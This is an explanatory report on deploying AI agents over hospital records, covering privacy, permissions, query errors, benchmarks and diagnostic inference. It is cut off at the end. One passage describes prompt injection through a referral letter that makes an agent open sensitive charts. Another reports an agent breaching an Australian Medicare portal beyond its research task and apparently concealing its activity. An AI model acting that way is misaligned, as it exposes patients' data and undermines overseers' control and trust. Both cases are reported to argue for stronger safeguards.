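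Neither experiment covered models trained on notes, which may still contain names. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical hospital tool trained on discharge summaries that still contained identifiers. While a doctor writes about one patient, the tool's autocomplete inserts another patient's name and follow-up appointment. They also suggest that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could undermine a hospital's claim under Safe Harbor that it has no actual knowledge that the data could identify patients, though the law on this is unsettled.

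### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight predicts future health events from past ones. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, aiming to predict events such as heart attacks across groups of patients so that the health service could act earlier. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the project, said that the pilot ran entirely inside NHS England's secure environment, where the model and the data stayed under NHS control. In King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), Richard Dobson, who co-leads the work, called the data "broad but shallow" and hoped to add clinicians' notes and test results.

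NHS England paused the project within a month of that announcement. Family doctors' representatives said nobody had told them that the model used GP data collected for Covid-19 research, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the work as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic, and a copy from July 2026 still lists the project as paused.

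medConfidential argues that the project went beyond its permission. It says that the original announcement barely mentioned the Covid-only limit, and that Health Data Research UK, the institute behind the project, approved the work internally without going to NHS England's independent advisory group. By medConfidential's account, the institute insisted that this was Covid research and that NHS England had made the decisions, and the UK's data protection regulator accepted both points. The group also quotes a paper that the researchers released in August 2026. They had trained several versions of the model and tested predictions of direct and indirect Covid outcomes, but had not asked to export any results before the pause. medConfidential therefore asks what evidence supported the benefits claimed in 2025.

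In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential adds that researchers should take findings out of a secure environment but leave the trained model inside, because it may contain patient data that nobody can check for. That is a reasonable default, but the claim that nobody can check is too strong. Researchers can test a model with random labels like those above, though a good result rules out only the leaks they tested for.

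Neither side reports that Foresight has leaked a record. The dispute is mostly about whether researchers are using the data for the purpose GPs were promised. A secure environment cannot resolve this because it only controls where researchers use the data.

### Permissions, logs and alerts

An agent that works for a doctor does not need all of the doctor's access. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that security experts warn an outsider could feed instructions to such an agent and make it look up sensitive information. The instructions might be in a referral letter that the agent reads. If the agent can open every chart that the doctor can, the person who wrote the letter in effect has the same access.

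The database should enforce the limits, because telling a model to protect privacy worked inconsistently in the re-identification tests. A hospital could give the agent no internet access and a read-only account limited to one patient or one study's cohort. Sean Kelly of the security company Imprivata suggests to Bettelheim that the agent's credentials should also expire after a set time.

Permissions do not stop an authorised employee from looking up a relative, the gap CNIL found in IQVIA's checks. To detect such lookups, a hospital needs a log that records the user, the question, each query, the patients whose rows reached the model, and anything that left the system. The log should distinguish rows that the database searched from rows that it returned. Counting everyone with diabetes may require searching a million records but reveals only one number, while a query that returns 40 full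 charts reveals much more.

Software can then alert staff when a user reads the records of patients who have no appointment with them or who share their surname or address. It can also look for pairs of counts that differ by one narrow condition, as in the 1941 example. A fixed limit on the number of charts works badly for agents, because a legitimate screening task may need hundreds. It is better to compare the charts an agent opened with the cohort that someone approved for the task.

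If 2,000 people use the system each day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will have to review 20 false alarms a day, along with any genuine alerts. The log needs its own protection because the questions contain patients' names and the answers contain inferred health statuses.

### Agents that nobody approved

A hospital can apply these controls only to agents it knows about. Imprivata surveyed 250 US healthcare leaders, and 72% said that people in their organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) specifies that this meant "at least occasionally", so the figure does not show that most agents are unapproved. Imprivata sells access-control products, so it has an interest in the finding.

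An AI tool can disclose patient information without anyone breaking into a system, as happened at an Ontario hospital on 23 September 2024. An AI note-taking program joined an online meeting about liver patients through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Removing the doctor from the invitation would have prevented the disclosure.

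An outside agent can also reach health data without authorisation. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent had been researching public health spending when it entered non-public parts of a government network, and it appeared to try to conceal its activity, according to a Cloud Security Alliance account cited by Bettelheim. *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026), published by the US health policy organisation KFF, describes the breach as another recent example of AI agents "going rogue".

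Rules for a hospital's own agents would not have stopped this agent, because it did not belong to the portal's operator. A hospital has to secure its databases against other people's agents too, and block its own agents from reaching systems outside their task, even when the task is as harmless as looking up public spending.

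## Checking that the agent retrieves the right records

An agent with exactly the right permissions can still retrieve the wrong records, because a query that names the wrong drug or week runs without raising an error.

In *ASCENT*, Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system at the drug company Bayer for analysing patient records. Over ten weeks, 36 people made 13,002 calls to it. All the mistakes that mattered came from queries that ran successfully and returned plausible numbers.

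### How a working query goes wrong

The user's term often differs from the one in the database. If a doctor asks about Lopressor, a brand name, but the database lists metoprolol tartrate, the search finds nothing, which suggests a problem. The error is harder to notice when the search finds only some of the patients. For example, if some prescriptions say "warfarin" and others use the brand name Coumadin, an agent that searches for one name misses patients whose prescriptions use only the other.

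Codes cause similar trouble. In an example from *FHIR-AgentBench* by Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), a user asked when a patient's respiratory rate had first been below 23 that day. The agent searched for 9279-1, the code for respiratory rate in LOINC, an international vocabulary for tests and measurements. The database used a local code, 220210, so the agent reported that there was no such measurement, although the record contained a rate of 21 at two in the morning. Another agent had to count measurements of a patient's ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening). It searched the procedures, but the database stores these measurements as observations, so it answered 0 when the correct answer was 68.

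Time conditions are easy to get slightly wrong. One question in the EHR-Complex test concerned patients whose first hospital stay included a particular bowel diagnosis and a kidney test. The agent started from each patient's first stay *with that diagnosis and test*, which for many patients was not their first stay. It then counted 771 patients who had a microbiology test during their next stay, instead of the correct 250. In another case from Qiao and colleagues, the agent added a 30-day limit to the phrase "a subsequent hospital admission" in the question, which cut the total from 14 patients to 3 and removed everyone insured by Medicare.

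Joins can multiply rows. If a patient had three blood tests and four diagnoses during one stay, joining the test and diagnosis tables produces 12 rows. An agent looking for the most common diagnoses among patients who had a certain test counted rows like these instead of patients. Three of the five diagnoses it returned were wrong, including acute respiratory failure, probably because very ill patients have the test many times. Joins can also lose rows. If an agent calculates the average number of prescriptions per patient by joining patients to prescriptions, an ordinary join leaves out patients with none, so the average is too high.

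### A faulty query and its correction

Laboratories report blood glucose in mg/dL or mmol/L, and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. Some databases contain both. Suppose a user asks how many patients have ever had a glucose result above 250 mg/dL, and an invented table contains six results:

| patient_id | value | unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | mg/dL |
| 1 | 280 | mg/dL |
| 2 | 16.2 | mmol/L |
| 3 | 140 | mg/dL |
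| 4 | 15.0 | mmol/L |
| 5 | 6.1 | mmol/L |

```sql
-- Faulty query: returns 2
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM glucose_tests
WHERE value > 250;

-- Corrected query: returns 3
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM glucose_tests
WHERE (unit = 'mg/dL'  AND value > 250)
   OR (unit = 'mmol/L' AND value * 18 > 250);
```

The faulty query returns two rows, both for patient 1, so it appears to find two patients. It misses patients 2 and 4, whose results convert to about 292 and 270 mg/dL. The corrected query converts the units and counts each person once.

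If patient 1 had had a third high result, the faulty query would have returned 3, the correct total, even though it had found only one of the three patients. Anyone checking an agent should therefore compare the list of patients as well as the total.

The corrected query still leaves out any result whose unit is blank or spelled unexpectedly, such as "MG/DL". The agent can find these by first counting the rows for each unit. It should also exclude impossible values, such as a 9999 entered for a failed test.

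### How often agents get the right answer

Many tests of record retrieval draw on *EHRSQL* by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023). The researchers polled staff at a South Korean university hospital about what they look up in patient records, and turned 1,742 responses from 222 people into 230 question templates. They used two US databases: eICU, which covers intensive care units at many hospitals, and an older version of MIMIC. Fifty-six of the templates could not be answered from these databases, and four graduate students spent five months writing the SQL for the rest.

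*From Conversation to Query Execution*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, adapts some of these questions for a test called EHR-ChatQA. Its 366 tasks use small demonstration versions of MIMIC-IV and eICU. Another language model plays a user who starts with a vague request, so the agent has to ask what the user means. In 286 tasks, the user gradually adds conditions. In the other 80, the user's next request depends on what the agent finds. For example, the user might ask for a generic drug after a search for the brand name fails. The best of seven models, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, averaged 81% on the first kind of task and 36% on the second.

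FHIR-AgentBench contains 2,931 questions about single patients, also adapted from EHRSQL, with the records in FHIR format. The best agent, again using o4-mini, answered 50% correctly. When it could not write code to sort through the records it had retrieved, it answered 20% correctly. The best scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B were between 44% and 47%. The researchers limited every model to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while an average patient's full record took about 3 million. Current models can read much more at once, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

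EHR-Complex, from June 2026, has 3,915 test questions on the full MIMIC-IV database. Qiao and colleagues evaluated 12 models, then ran newer commercial models to find the hardest questions. The table shows results, averaged over six topics, for two of the 12 models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4.1, and for three of the newer ones.

| Model | Questions about one patient | Questions about groups | All |
|---|---|---|---|
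| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 41% | 63% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85% | 40% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 36% |

Every model did much worse on questions about groups of patients than on questions about single patients. A small mistake in a date or medical code may not affect the answer for one patient, but across thousands it changes who belongs to the group. Kimi-K2.5 misread the question in 38% of its failures, while GPT-4.1 more often understood the question but wrote faulty SQL (41%). Failed searches for medical codes caused about 30% of each model's failures.

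These scores probably understate how well agents handle everyday requests. Software generated the questions from templates, and the correct queries contain an average of 32 joins, conditions and other components. The grading is also strict. For one question, the agent had to find patients with a specific asthma code who later had a certain hormone test and a prescription for acetaminophen. It found 33 patients instead of 15, because it included other asthma codes and any drug name containing "acetaminophen". Including the other codes was wrong, but a clinician might well have wanted the additional drugs. Few of the failures were due to bad questions, however. Reviewers checked 500 questions that none of the newer models had solved and judged 95% of them valid.

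Ziletti and colleagues cite their own earlier work for an accuracy above 95% on routine descriptive questions, which are among the easier ones. A hospital therefore needs to know which kinds of questions its staff will ask.

Doctors also leave things out when they talk to a colleague. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysAssistBench, a test of 324 four-request conversations built from MIMIC-IV records. Many requests rely on what came before, as in "given all this". The researchers gave eight models both the original requests and fully explicit versions. Average scores were two to three points lower with the original wording when it used a pronoun or left out a verb, and 5.3 points lower when it referred to the whole clinical picture. On that last kind of request, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.1%, compared with 63.8% on the explicit version.

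Scores were around 60% even when the request was explicit, so implicit wording is only part of the problem. Across all 14 models in the study, scores averaged 83% for looking up a single fact and 48% for gathering information from several sources. Some of the requests in the second group also required the model to interview a simulated patient, which every model did badly, so the 48% doesn't measure retrieval alone.

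Results from later in 2026 are better, though on different questions. Ziletti and colleagues wrote about 150 questions, each containing a known trap such as mixed glucose units, and ran them on records from US hospitals and clinics in two database formats. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5 avoided the trap in 62% to 84% of cases, depending on the database format and the software around the model. A fixed procedure that wrote and ran a query without reviewing the result avoided it in only about 50%, even with capable models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) writing the SQL. Inspecting tables and revising queries evidently helps a lot, but telling the agent to criticise its own work did not help consistently. Answers that avoided the trap could still contain other mistakes, so the share of fully correct answers may be lower.

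### Asking the same question five times

An agent may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, then over five attempts it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being right every time and a 99.999% chance (1 − 0.1⁵) of being right at least once. A vendor could truthfully advertise the second figure, but a clinician who asks only once can't choose the best of five answers.

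EHR-ChatQA includes both measures. The last column shows how often each model would have succeeded in all five runs if its errors had been independent and every task had been equally hard.

| Task and model | Average run | Right at least once | Right all five times | Expected all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added conditions, o4-mini | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% | 36% |
| Added conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% | 21% |
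| Changing requests, o4-mini | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Changing requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

The models got some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so their results were more consistent across runs than if their errors had been independent. The effect was stronger in EHR-Complex, where Qwen3.5-397B answered 62% of a sample of 783 questions correctly in an average run and 53% correctly in all four runs. The second figure would have been 15% if errors were independent.

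In EHR-ChatQA, runs differed because the simulated user phrased its questions differently each time. For example, a user who had asked about patients with diabetes might continue, "How many of those are over 65?", and the agent would keep the restriction to diabetes. If the user instead asked, "And what about their age, specifically over 65?", the agent could drop the restriction and search all patients.

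Running a question several times and comparing the answers catches this kind of mistake but misses errors that recur. EHR-ChatQA examined failed runs of the two models in the table. When a model failed a task in only some runs, the cause was faulty SQL 75% of the time. When it failed in all five runs, the most common cause (52%) was failing to find all the database's terms for what the user asked about. An agent that never searches for Coumadin will give the same wrong count every time, so five matching answers are weak evidence that the count is right.

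### Questions the database cannot answer

Hospital staff told the EHRSQL researchers that they wanted to know when a patient's next check-up was, whether a patient had signed a consent form and what side effects a drug had. The databases contained none of this. An agent that tries to answer anyway may use a similar column instead, such as the date of the last visit, and the result will look normal.

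A question that the database cannot answer is different from one whose correct answer is "none". About 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have an empty correct answer, for example because the patient never received the drug. EHRSQL's answerable questions always have a result, so an agent that treats every empty result as a failed search would do well on them but badly in a hospital. Treating every empty result as a true "none" is also dangerous, as the agent that reported no ostomy measurements showed.

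An agent should also decline a question that it could answer in principle but would probably get wrong. The *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024), which describes a competition based on the same questions, includes this requirement in its definition of a reliable system.

Recent agents still answer too readily. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases from MIMIC-IV, with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The possible answers included "lack of data", for cases such as judging whether a CT scan was followed by kidney injury within 48 hours when the record contains no kidney test from those hours. The systems chose the right answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. All of them gave a definite answer when they should have declined more often than the reverse. These figures depend partly on other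 models' judgement, because the researchers set the correct answers mainly by combining the verdicts of three models. All three agreed on 556 cases, and clinicians decided the 11 on which all three gave different verdicts.

The way a hospital scores its agent can hide this problem. Suppose it asks two agents 100 questions, 20 of which the database cannot answer:

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
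| Answerable: right | 72 | 70 |
| Answerable: wrong | 8 | 3 |
| Answerable: declined | 0 | 7 |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 20 | 2 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 0 | 18 |
| Share of all answers given that are right | 72% | 93% |

If the hospital had tested the agents on only the 80 answerable questions, agent A would have scored 90% and agent B 88%. But in use, more than a quarter of A's answers would be wrong.

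### Building a local test

A hospital should write its own test questions, partly because models may have memorised the published ones, as many have memorised MIMIC-IV's layout. *LuthorSQL* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on questions from public tests that use general databases rather than health records. The model received each question and the name of the database, but had no access to the tables. Its queries still returned the right result for 79% to 95% of questions, depending on the test, and many matched the published SQL word for word. When the researchers renamed the tables and columns and reworded the questions, an agent that could explore the database did just as well as before, so memory doesn't account for all of its skill.

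The best test questions are the ones staff already ask the hospital's data team. Testers should keep the original wording, including brand names, abbreviations and vague follow-ups, and report results for questions about one patient separately from those about groups. A measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points with 200 questions and about eight with 50.

Two people who know the database should independently write the SQL for each answer. If their results differ, the question may have more than one reasonable meaning, and the testers can reword it or accept a request for clarification as the right response. The answer file should list the patients or rows each result is based on, as FHIR-AgentBench does, so that testers can tell whether the agent failed to find the records or found them and misread them.

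Perhaps one question in five should be unanswerable, and some of the others should have a correct answer of zero. Each question needs at least five runs, some with different wording. The results should include the average accuracy, the share of questions the agent got right every time, and how often it declined to answer.

The testers also need to keep every query, its results and the model version. They should read the queries behind the failures and behind a sample of correct answers, since the faulty glucose query could have produced the right total. Chatrath and colleagues logged every step their systems took and checked for shortcuts that clinicians had ruled out. When they counted only correct answers reached without such shortcuts, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and different systems ranked highest.

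Reading every query takes time, so it helps to know which results are suspicious. At Bayer, an unlikely zero, an almost perfect match or a count that surprised a clinician often meant that the agent had used the wrong table, vocabulary or unit. Bayer's system can show how many patients have each code that the agent plans to search for. In the respiratory rate example, it would have shown no patients with code 9279-1. Because respiratory rate is so commonly measured, that would have been a clear sign that the hospital recorded it under another code.

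## Checking what the agent concludes about a patient's health

An agent can retrieve every relevant row about a patient and still draw the wrong conclusion about her diabetes. Hospital staff write records to treat patients, bill for care and keep track of what they did, so even an accurate entry can be misleading evidence of someone's health.

### How correct entries mislead

A billing code may record only a suspicion. Suppose an inpatient's discharge summary says "probable pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung). If a diagnosis is still "probable" at discharge, US coding rules let the hospital code it as if tests had confirmed it. An agent that built the patient's timeline from billing codes would then include a clot that no scan had found.

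A code can also stand in for a different disease. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested a diagnostic agent on MIMIC-IV cases by comparing its answers with the recorded diagnoses. In one case, the recorded diagnosis was diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall. The agent repeatedly answered epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of the fat on the bowel's outer surface, and this was consistent with the radiology report. But ICD-9 has no code for epiploic appendagitis, so diverticulitis had been recorded instead, and the agent's answer was scored as wrong.

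Doctors often start a note by copying the previous one, so the same statement can appear in several notes. If a patient's discharge summary said "on insulin" although the ward had stopped her insulin that morning, notes from April, June and September might all repeat it. An agent that treated the summary and the three notes as four separate observations would wrongly conclude that she injects insulin at home.

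Missing test results are ambiguous. If a hospital has no blood sugar results for a patient over nearly two years, she may have been well, or her family doctor may have tested her every three months. Some research software treats missing results as normal. For example, public code for the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing), gives an organ a 0 if the patient has no measurements for it. Clinicians criticised this when they reviewed the code for *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026).

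Hospitals also measure people more often when they are ill. Suppose the ward took 20 blood sugar readings from patient 417 in March, averaging 190 mg/dL, and a clinic had taken two in the previous year, averaging 115. The average of all 22 is 183, which mostly reflects her blood sugar while she was recovering from infection and surgery. An agent estimating her usual level has to separate the two settings, even though all 22 readings are correct.

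### Setting the right answers

To test an inferred health status, a hospital needs a reference standard, a set of answers that it treats as correct. Clinicians usually produce these answers by reading the charts, and they first need a written definition of the status. For "diabetes before the operation", the definition might require one of two things from before the operation: HbA1c results of 6.5% or more on two different dates, or a clinician's diagnosis. It would also exclude family history and say how to handle copied text. A patient with only one raised result, such as patient 417, would be labelled "uncertain".

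Two clinicians then read each chart independently, without seeing the agent's answer, and a third settles any disagreements. How often the first two agree is a check on the definition itself. Suppose each finds diabetes in 10 of 100 charts, and they both say yes for six charts and no for 86. They agree on 92%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each said yes to a random tenth of the charts would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

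κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.56, the definition probably needs more work before anyone uses it to judge an agent.

Clinicians should also review cases where the agent disagrees with the record. In a blinded review of 181 of Zhang and colleagues' cases, physicians accepted both the agent's diagnosis and the recorded one in 81.8%, and only the agent's in another eight cases (4.4%).

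### Why most flagged patients may be healthy

Once the hospital has the answers, it can calculate the agent's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the agent flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the agent does not flag.

High values of both do not mean that a flagged patient probably has the disease. Suppose an agent with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity screens 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have the disease:

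| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flagged patients (32%) have the disease. The agent wrongly flags just 2% of healthy patients, but they outnumber patients with the disease 99 to 1. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same agent would correctly flag 1,900 of 10,000 patients and wrongly flag 160, so 92% of those flagged would have it. Precision measured in such a clinic is therefore a poor guide to precision when screening a whole hospital.

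Rare diseases also make sensitivity hard to measure. A random sample of 500 charts would contain about five patients with the disease, too few for a useful estimate. Reviewing 500 of the unflagged charts would probably find none of the five missed patients. Reviewers can sample more heavily from unflagged charts that contain some hint of the disease, such as a related drug, and weight the results to match the whole hospital. They still need to include some charts without any hint, since the agent may miss patients with such charts most often.

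An overall figure can hide poor performance in one group. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and the agent finds 79 of the 80 who are under 75 but only 16 of the 20 who are older. Its sensitivity is 95% overall, but 99% for the younger group and 80% for the older one. With only 20 patients in the older group, the true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the hospital would need to review more older patients' charts.

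Zhang and colleagues found that diagnoses were less accurate for older patients on both of their MIMIC-IV tests, and that accuracy differed less between men and women. They could not tell whether the lower accuracy for older patients came from the model, harder cases or the way staff document their care.

### Comparing a model with billing codes

Billing codes are a convenient reference standard because they already exist for every patient, but they can differ from a model's reading of the notes. Researchers have begun to examine these differences, as in *Evaluating Large Language model against Structured EHR Diagnoses* (2026), a poster from OHDSI, the organisation behind the OMOP format. *Augmenting Structured Diagnoses through Effective Use of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2026) adds a comparison with experts. In that study, the model GPT-OSS read outpatient notes about patients aged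 up to 21 and listed the diagnoses as ICD-10 codes. Its codes exactly matched the codes recorded for the same visits 18.7% of the time, or 33.3% if any code in the same category counted as a match.

Judged by the billing codes alone, the model would look useless. But clinical experts also reviewed 130 of the notes, and their judgements gave a different picture:

| Compared with expert review | Precision | Recall |
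|---|---|---|
| Model, exact code | 84% | 49% |
| Billing codes, exact code | 94% | 27% |
| Model, same category | 92% | 62% |
| Billing codes, same category | 94% | 43% |

The billing codes were usually right but missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts found. The model found more of these diagnoses but also made more mistakes. The diagnoses it missed tended to be ones the experts considered less important or less certain. The model's list is better for finding patients who might have a condition, but the codes may still be the safer choice for a study that must exclude anyone without the condition, even though they would leave out many patients who have it.

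These results come from children and young adults in outpatient care. The record of an older hospital patient with ten conditions and years of copied notes could be much harder for the model to analyse.

### Deriving a clinical score

Many health statuses are calculated. M4Bench contains 28 tasks that require such calculations, including SOFA scores, stages of kidney injury and suspected infection, mostly on MIMIC-IV. Ill and colleagues removed the finished results from the database and asked agents to reproduce them. In half the runs, the agent also received a written procedure with the formulas, time limits, relevant measurement codes and rules for missing data. Two clinicians reviewed each procedure.

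| Models | Measure | Without procedure | With procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 | Values that match | 70.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 | Runs that pass every check | 13 of 280 | 25 of 280 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | Values that match | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | Runs that pass every check | 25 of 280 | 37 of 280 |

The procedure helped a lot, but more than 85% of runs still failed at least one check. Most of the failed GPT runs included the right patients or events but calculated some values wrongly. A researcher would then see a complete table in which five-sixths of the values are right, with no easy way to tell which are wrong.

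An agent can, for example, misapply the rule for suspected infection. The rule requires an antibiotic and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes), with the culture taken no more than 72 hours before the antibiotic or 24 hours after it. Suppose patient 417 received her first antibiotic at 8 p.m. on 3 March and staff took a blood culture 38 hours later, at 10 a.m. on 5 March. She does not meet the definition, although the same gap would have counted if the culture had come first. An agent that allowed 72 hours in both directions would wrongly mark her as having a suspected infection.

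On the easier version of this task, the procedure raised the share of matching values from 72% to 82%, but none of the 20 runs passed every check. The agents often paired an antibiotic with the wrong culture when several cultures qualified.

Ill and colleagues also tested which part of the procedure mattered. On eight tasks, complete clinical rules without database-specific instructions raised the match rate by 16 percentage points. The full procedure added only two more points, which could have been due to chance. In a separate test on ten tasks, a procedure written for a different task had no effect. A hospital that has written a careful definition for its chart reviewers should therefore give the agent that definition.

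All these figures measure agreement with public research code, and that code is sometimes clinically doubtful. An agent that left a SOFA component blank because nobody had measured that organ's function would lose marks, although many clinicians would prefer its answer.

### Working through a whole case

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. The agent searches a Stanford patient's de-identified record, interprets the findings, places orders and writes a note. Physicians reviewed every task, and the researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints.

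GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of the tasks in an average attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three attempts. An agent had to pass every checkpoint to complete a task, and tasks had 6.7 checkpoints on average. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time would therefore complete only about 46% of tasks if its errors were independent.

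Averaged over the models, clinical reasoning accounted for 50% of the failed checkpoints and retrieval for only 12%. Those shares depend partly on how many checkpoints of each kind the test contains, but they suggest that finding the data is no longer the main difficulty. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at the two best models and found few conclusions that were simply wrong. More often, the agent understood the problem but left out something necessary, such as a dose, a follow-up test or a safety warning. The agents also misstated facts, as when Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug that was listed in the chart.

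Questions about why a patient's health changed are even harder. In real records, several things usually change at once and nobody knows for certain what caused what. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 100 invented people, each with one to five years of daily measurements, occasional examinations, and events such as illnesses or a new exercise routine. A program made each event raise or lower particular measurements by a set amount, so the researchers knew the cause of every change.

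The best method, Gemini 3 Flash with search tools, answered 62.9% of the questions correctly. It scored 94.8% on questions about trends but 25.3% on questions about causes, where no method scored above 31%. When asked to compare a measurement before and during an event, GPT-5.2 counted back 14 days from the event's end instead of its start. An agent could easily make the same error with patient 417's hospital stay, and its "before" period would then include the operation and the insulin.

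Li and colleagues expect real records to be messier than those in the test, so a high score would not prove that an agent is ready for them. A low score would be inconclusive too, because the researchers did not test doctors, who might also struggle to rank nine overlapping events by the size of their effects.

### What MIRA achieved

The most favourable result comes from MIRA, an agent developed mainly in Dresden and Heidelberg and described in *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Nature, June 2026). According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers recreated more than 500 real emergency cases in a simulated hospital. MIRA questioned a virtual patient, ordered and interpreted tests, and decided on treatment and admission. MIRA and the physicians in the comparison group used the same 11 tools,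 which offered more than 85,000 possible actions.

*Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) reports that MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was nearly 88%, against 78% for the physicians, so its error rate was little more than half of theirs. The test used real patients' histories and results, and the agent had to decide what information to request, which is much closer to medical work than answering exam questions. TU Dresden also describes MIRA's treatment decisions as safe and in line with guidelines.

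Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, called the study careful but pointed out that conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, accounted for most of MIRA's lead over the physicians. Both MIRA and the physicians did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, where the gap was also smallest. MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians, which may explain part of its advantage. Ordering more tests could still be a good strategy, but in a real hospital each one costs money and can produce a false alarm. Another Sheffield researcher, Midhun Parakkal Unni, noted that the underlying model may have been trained on papers based on MIMIC-IV.

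The virtual patient is the largest departure from real care. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes it as a second AI agent that shared only information from the actual records. Those records contain what the original doctor asked about and thought worth writing down, so some of the history-taking was already done. A real patient may forget a symptom, contradict themselves or be too ill to answer, and a doctor in the room can see if they are grey and sweating.

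Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the MIRA team, tested part of this problem with another agent on 551 emergency cases covering seven diseases. The agent was right in 90.6% of cases when the virtual patient had the real history, and in 70.2% when the researchers withheld the history and let the virtual patient give unreliable answers. The drop shows how much the agent had relied on a truthful and well-informed patient, though real patients are rarely as unhelpful as this virtual one.

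In the same study, the best model that could run locally, Qwen-3.5, reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.2 through a cloud service. On these cases, at least, a hospital could keep records on its own machines for greater privacy and lose almost no accuracy.

### How far to trust the agent's confidence

If an agent could flag its doubtful conclusions, staff could concentrate on checking those. Zhang and colleagues compared several possible signals of doubt, using the model GLM-4.5-Air. One was the probability that the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis. Another was how firmly its explanation was worded. For a third, they ran each case five times and measured how similar the five diagnoses were.

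Each signal was scored by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct case receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Agreement between runs scored 0.860, and the model's own probability scored 0.747. The firmness of the final diagnosis and explanation predicted whether the diagnosis was right no better than agreement did. Explanations with more medical terms were no more likely to be correct.

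The difference matters most when information is missing. When the researchers withheld the patients' histories, the agent became less accurate on pneumonia, yet it gave a higher probability and used firmer wording. Across the whole test, its answers agreed much less from one run to the next.

The researchers then simulated a rule under which the agent would handle a case alone if its agreement score was at least 0.90:

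| | Cases | Wrong diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 272 | 3 | 98.9% |
| Clinician reviews | 279 | 49 | 82.4% |

This helps direct clinicians' attention, but it takes about five times as much computing and, like repeating a database query, does not catch mistakes that the agent makes every time. On a harder set of published case reports, the AUC fell to 0.719. In one of those cases, the agent repeatedly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

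A hospital also can't simply copy the 0.90 threshold. Changing only the software that compared the five answers raised the share of cases that passed a threshold of 0.85 from 63% to 74%, with no gain in accuracy. Each hospital has to set its own threshold using cases with known answers, and check whether the rule sends older patients' cases to review more often than other patients' or misses more of the agent's errors in them.

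### Linking each claim to the record

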